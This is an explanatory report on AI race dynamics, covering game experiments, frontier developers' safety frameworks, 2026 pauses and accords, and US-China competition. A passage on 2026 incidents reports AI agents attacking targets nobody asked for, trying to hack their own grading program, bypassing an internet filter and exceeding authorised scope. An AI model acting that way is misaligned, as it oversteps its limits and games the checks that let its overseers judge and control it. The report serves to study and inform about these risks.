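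It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of questions about expected earnings. Its behaviour also depended on the story around the game, even when the rules were identical. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories.

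Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's choices in the gambling task had almost no connection with how they played, but comparing them with the models is uneven because nobody told the human players how bold to be.

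Only two models, both small ones from OpenAI, played in larger races.

| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano's rates in the larger races were far above the 54 per cent in its two-player races, but the extra rivals may not be the reason. The larger races also had different payoffs and longer instructions, and Pham and colleagues ran no two-player races under those conditions.

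Position had no consistent effect in these larger races either. Without instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With bold instructions, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because companies that have often chosen Unsafe tend to become leaders, a problem that also affects the experiment with people.

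These results don't show how a company's managers or a government would behave. They are more relevant to organisations that let AI agents make decisions, since the choice of model and a one-sentence instruction changed the level of risk so much. But a model that picks a move labelled "Safe" in a short game might not take precautions in real work.

### A role-playing game with governments and companies

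In all these games, a competitor can only advance quickly or slowly. Players of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the development of AI, have many more options. They represent the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, based on the recollections of three people who ran them.

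According to these facilitators, technology companies generally ended up racing one another. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Competitors usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and one of the most common moves was stealing models or the secrets behind them.

The races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to keep the winner from deploying its system. In other games, several teams reached transformative AI at the same time. Some ended up cooperating, but usually only after a government had nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them.

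"Generally" is the facilitators' impression, not a measured rate. Some of them also helped write the study, and dramatic endings are easier to remember than quiet ones. The game also makes a race likely from the start, because its designers built it around race-like conditions, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. We therefore can't use the 43 games to estimate how likely a real race is, or how often one would end in war.

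These experiments are more useful for finding moves that the mathematical models leave out. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a desperate follower can only gamble on its own technology, but in Intelligence Rising it can attack the leader's technology. Katzke and Futerman warn that a leader may then face a war even if it has taken every precaution. Theft can also shrink a lead that a competitor was counting on for time to do safety work.

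The games left the facilitators more worried about military conflict over AI and convinced them that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. But players found it hard to trust one another even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, and deception was common. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not have this problem because they could see every move their rival made.

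## The frontier developers, 2023 to 2026: commitments loosened, matched and kept

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could only choose Safe or Unsafe. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have to decide how long to test a model, how closely to guard it and whether to release it. Many now publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. When a company changes its framework, outsiders can compare the versions and read the reasons it gives.

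A company may loosen a rule because it fears falling behind, because the rule has worked badly, or because new evidence suggests the danger is smaller than it thought. Only the first reason fits a race to the bottom. A company with that motive should be willing to keep the rule if competitors had to follow it too. One that thinks the rule works badly would drop it even without competitors, and one with new evidence should be able to show it.

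Past changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show how hard it is to separate motives in practice. In October 2024 the company began allowing six months of improvements to a model before a full new assessment, instead of three, because it said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. It also stopped treating an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it originally had in mind required them. By Anthropic's account, the first change fixed a bad rule and the second reflected a new judgement of the danger. But both also saved work, which a company in a race would welcome.

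### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The framework defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Its original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

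Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, omits this promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures unilaterally because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

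Here Anthropic openly states its fear of falling behind. But it adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its rule because it expected that a rival might drop its precautions, not because a particular rival had. Saleska and Engel found something similar among state officials, who relaxed pollution rules for fear of losing factories, though factories rarely moved.

Anthropic also accepts common limits, at least on paper. An appendix lists three situations in which its competitors' behaviour would bind it.

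| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
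| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.1, which took effect in April.

The table has no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Disaster is most likely in that situation in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with public information. That situation is also closer to late 2026 than the one in the first row. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier together in September. The second row would bind Anthropic only if it had strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor near the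 frontier, and companies keep much of that evidence private.

Some of the models cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's credible restraint makes the race safer, partly because its rivals slow down too. However, neither model includes the loss that Anthropic stresses, which is that a safety-minded lab could no longer study the most capable systems. Anthropic could be right if most useful safety research comes from that lab and requires its own frontier models, but the case for keeping up is weaker if researchers can do much of that work on slightly older models.

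Anthropic had also come to think that a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability was too rigid, and it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its system is safe. This explains why Anthropic replaced lists with arguments, but not why it dropped its commitment to pause, since a company can promise to pause until it has a good argument. Anthropic makes that promise for the case where it has a significant lead.

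The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and both its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Anthropic thus replaced a limit on its own conduct with more disclosure, which, by Gan's reasoning about audits, can make each step safer but leaves the incentive to hurry in place.

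### What to do about a careless rival

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was the second version. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

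Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew particular criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Taken literally, though, the clause does not let OpenAI lower its precautions first. If every developer followed the same clause, none could start a race to the bottom. The clause becomes dangerous when at least one developer has no such rule, because that developer's behaviour then determines how far the others may lower their precautions.

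The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because small increases from several developers can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that another developer would add an independent 2 per cent chance by relaxing its safeguards. The total rises to only 11.8 per cent, which the developer might call a small increase. If five developers make the same calculation, the total reaches about 19 per cent, nearly double the original risk.

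OpenAI loosened other requirements in the same revision. According to Fortune, critics objected that it had replaced mandatory testing for the ability to spread disinformation with a voluntary consideration. New evidence does not easily explain that change, because studies were finding chatbots highly persuasive. But OpenAI may have judged the old rule mistaken because it thought this risk did not belong in a framework for the most severe harms.

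Reports of shorter testing are harder to interpret. The Decoder mentions reports from the same month that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but automation may be another. The revised framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a company that automates its tests can run more of them in less time. The length of a review alone is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous faults it would miss.

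The most direct accusation came in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. So far these are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If the state can prove them, they will be stronger evidence than any change to a framework, because they concern what the company did.

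### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". A safety-minded company publishes its techniques, which others can adopt. Its good practices also attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices to hire such people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

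The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that developers can match a competitor's safety commitments instead of racing to the bottom, at least when it comes to publishing a framework. Eleven other companies have adopted one since Anthropic published the first, and GovAI adds that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But writing a framework slows a company down very little. Competitors have good reason to copy a practice that attracts recruits and customers and causes little delay, but much less reason to copy one that could require holding back a model for six months. Anthropic's promise to pause was of the second kind, and the company withdrew it, partly because it could not count on others to pause too.

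The companies still differ in how independent experts grade their safety. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading developers, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems far more capable than today's.

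Those grades don't fit a simple race to the bottom, in which the best companies would have sunk to the level of the worst. They also don't prove Amodei right. The highest-graded companies are among the leaders, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with private information, the strongest teams take the most precautions even though competition makes every team less careful. The grading method may also favour companies that publish a lot about their safety work.

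Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. By his account, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and even the best current practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks the effect would be weaker. Their disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's example improves other companies' precautions and how much its models make those companies hurry, neither of which anyone has measured.

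### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

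OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A pure race to the bottom would rule out such delays. Anthropic, whose agents had hacked into other organisations, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

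OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

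Competitors did not visibly stop in response to these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its own pause, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's broader pause, though with restricted access at first. These launches are weak evidence that anyone tried to exploit a rival's pause, because the companies must have done most of the work on the models beforehand. It would be stronger evidence if a competitor had started a larger training run or cut its tests when it heard that OpenAI had stopped, but outsiders can't see those decisions.

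The launches also show that the pauses were limited. Each company stopped some training but kept selling and releasing models, so it lost much less than it would have by leaving the market. By November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro. This suggests OpenAI did not intend a lasting stop.

Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI showed more foresight when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the fault in its own tests and acted before the public could use the model. But after the summer's accidents, it presumably knew what to look for and had more to lose from another failure.

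The Hugging Face attack was close to the kind of serious but survivable accident that could help decide between Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. Tan expects such an accident to change little, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it could end a race. After the attack, the two leading companies stopped part of their work for weeks and their chief executives began to call for a slower pace, but the race continued. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence for Fudenberg and Koh's model than it would be if another developer's systems had caused the accident, because OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and its reputation.

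### Calls to slow down together

In a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, some people asked the whole industry to slow down. The letter came out before OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, or soon afterwards. Amodei took up the title phrase in September. Pacing means developing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, and Amodei stresses that it does not mean halting training.

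He says he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI systems have begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He argues that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

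Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

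Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to adopt evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities could make a slower pace harder to sustain, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains more from secretly racing the longer it can hide a new capability.

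Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can have its own reasons to wait. Those reasons are strong when a faulty model would embarrass the company, but weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people.

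Other critics thought the proposal would protect the companies already in front. Alberto writes that some saw it as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and others as falling far short of the halt to the technology that some people want. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a share sale, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage".

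That phrase is less damning than it sounds, because a common limit is meant to let a company slow down without losing its place. Whether the plan is protectionist depends on whom its rules would burden most. Audits and paperwork are hardest on small companies, so a leader could use them to keep newcomers out, though Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work of this kind. A limit on the speed of the most advanced research would restrict the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, unless it also stopped the followers from overtaking. The charge of protectionism is therefore stronger against some parts of the plan than others, and Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still expect his company to benefit.

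### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

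Under the one-page agreement, each company is to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, as does an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law.

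Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or method for testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. It also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects the race to continue.

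The accord includes a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan and begins the second with regular meetings about standards, but it leaves out the limits on the rate of progress. The companies signed the part that interferes least with their work, as one would expect if competition discourages burdensome precautions more than easy ones. But Trump's opposition to a slowdown may explain the omission just as well, since he would not have signed an accord that included one.

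### How far OpenAI matched the pledge

The promise of embedded evaluators is an example of one company matching another. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks. In October it announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models.

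Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may have a reason to be lenient.

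OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ for the four organisations involved, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish them.

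Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

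OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and fears that it is retreating from that promise. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He also thinks Anthropic's arrangement falls short of full access.

OpenAI did partly match Anthropic's commitment, two months after promising to. The obstacle seems to have been secrecy more than speed, because an evaluator who reads internal documents delays a company very little but could leak valuable knowledge. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to match Anthropic's promise, but it also made OpenAI's secrets more valuable, which was a reason to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators also matter for the next step of Amodei's plan, since companies can hardly agree to slow down if nobody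 can check how fast each is going.

### From promises to law

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to act. His second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the law.

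Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much force. He argues that a company determined to game a risk report could do so, and Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is likewise separate from its Preparedness Framework. A law could stop companies from weakening the framework it requires, while competition still affected the stricter promises in their voluntary one.

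Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant party. If competition were the only obstacle, he should say yes. But Amodei also says that the benefits of AI are great and that developers can build it safely, and both of these reasons for going ahead would still apply under a treaty with every rival.

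## The United States and China: how far they are racing

American developers often cite China as a reason not to slow down. The argument depends on the two states behaving like the competitors in the models, who want the same thing, gain far more by getting it first, know something about their rival's progress, and can go faster by dropping precautions. The United States and China fit this description only in part, and they fit it better in military AI and computer chips than in the pursuit of superintelligence.

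### American policy

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This race has no finishing line, so it is closer to Hörner's perpetual race than to a contest that the first superintelligence would settle.

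The plan directs agencies to remove rules that slow AI down and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding federal money. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The administration was thus willing to support precautions that delay developers very little, but the plan contains nothing that would make a company hold back a model.

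President Trump has since rejected a slowdown. On 26 September 2026, a day after the United States and China announced talks on AI risks, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch.

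Competition seems to be part of Trump's motive for developing AI quickly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But someone who thinks AI is almost completely good has a reason to develop it quickly even without a rival, and nobody can say whether Trump would accept limits if China did.

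### Chips for a rival

Export controls are the most direct way the United States competes with China, because they are meant to slow China down. The US government has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
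| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres |

The last of these closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad when they couldn't buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of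 about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. The largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips, so the rule also covers projects far below the frontier.

The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies, and it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration abandoned in 2025, replacing one set of worldwide chip controls with another.

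The H200 sales are harder to reconcile with an all-out race. A state that thought losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up, even for a share of the revenue. The sales make more sense if officials expect China to remain a competitor and want its developers to depend on American chips, an argument that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made for the H20.

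China has not taken full advantage of the offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to build its own chips, an effort he thinks is probably many years behind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. If Chinese companies are passing up better chips to support domestic ones, China is giving up speed now for independence later, which would be a strange choice if it expected superintelligence to decide the competition within a few years rather than over a longer period.

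### What Beijing wants from AI

In 2017 China set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its later plans put more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, directs officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models months behind the frontier, and the policy sets no date for reaching general AI.

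Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which would include any modern chatbot. Some Chinese companies have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of aiming for superintelligence. But the government could support such companies to improve the country's factories and hospitals without sharing their aim.

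China could also have a secret state project. But training frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips, and China is short of them. A project on that scale would have to take chips from the companies that AI Plus relies on, so outsiders might detect it from what those companies could no longer do.

China's safety rules don't show a simple race to the bottom either. Since August 2023, developers have had to put many public chatbots and similar services through a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator softened these rules before they took effect. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version required them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The State Council also listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Fear of falling behind would explain both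 changes, but so would complaints from industry or a preference for narrower rules. China has continued to add narrower rules, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025.

The rules are less reassuring about catastrophic risks. They focus heavily on political content and exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, so they barely cover how a developer uses a powerful model internally. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Li Qiang presented three days after the American plan came out, covers a wider range of dangers. It calls for risk testing and international cooperation on safety and gives the United Nations a central role, but like the American plan, it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

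### The size of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The estimates for late 2026 given at the start (six and a half months, and up to nine) suggest that the gap has not changed much.

These comparisons cover released models, so they leave out any models American companies use only internally. Developers can also train models to do well on public tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, because if progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays seven months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

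An average lag is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. That defence depends on how well the best Chinese model can break into a computer and how well the defenders' tools can stop it. A model that is seven months behind overall could be further behind in hacking, or level with American models.

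American developers can learn more about Chinese models than Chinese developers can learn about American ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American researchers can study them in detail. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing doesn't include a case where the follower's position is clearer than the leader's. A leader with this advantage could in principle be more careful, because it would see a challenge coming. But the advantage depends on the follower continuing to publish, and a Chinese developer that had nearly caught up would have a good reason to stop.

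### Military AI: speed against testing

The Pentagon has said it will accept less safety for more speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He calls military AI a race and tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's aims match what people want from it, though Hegseth doesn't define the term. He doesn't estimate either risk or name any kind of system for which safety should come first.

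Hegseth backs this preference with procedures. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. He also wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. His list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself as an obstacle, though he might mean only obstacles that keep systems from being tested promptly.

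Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. This criticism goes slightly too far, because Hegseth does ask for measures of how AI affects missions, but he doesn't ask for any measure of how often AI systems fail. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a strategy for AI on warships and with Marine Corps units also puts fast adoption ahead of reliability. Those systems have to work when an enemy has cut off communications and nobody elsewhere can correct a mistake.

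Hegseth never names China in the strategy. He refers only to "adversaries" and writes that the United States already leads them. His reason for hurrying resembles the leader's in Hörner's model, because he wants to build on the lead and worries more about slow adoption than about a reckless rival.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon has shortened its tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the independent office that oversees the testing of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant work was getting in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the office had lost some of its capacity for oversight. It was overseeing fewer programmes, and its remaining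 staff had more work than they could handle and too little expertise for some programmes.

This is good evidence that the Pentagon weakened a check on its weapons, but it does not show that competition with China led it to deploy unsafe AI. The office oversees all kinds of weapons, GAO did not measure how long AI systems spend in testing, and Hegseth gave cost as a reason along with speed. The cuts also came before the AI strategy, though they will matter more as the office receives more systems to examine under it.

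American targeting doctrine refers to rivals more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas a human starts the action now. The document cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons the military may need "completely autonomous systems." It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human takes part in every critical decision.

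### Drones and budgets

American spending on autonomous weapons has grown quickly. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget. In 2023, it launched Replicator, a programme explicitly meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly fielded hundreds.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its organisers want it to start operating by October 2027. They plan to consult Congress about its powers, but if Congress passes no law, they expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has. Many of the command's drones may still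 have human pilots. Noah Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the word "autonomous" is itself in dispute. This makes it hard to count any country's autonomous weapons.

Much less is public about the Chinese side. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from Chinese military contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is old and can't be compared directly with the American budget line, which includes drones and other hardware. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how state-directed projects, competitions and contracts turn China's civilian AI into military equipment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to help it decide and act faster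 than its opponents.

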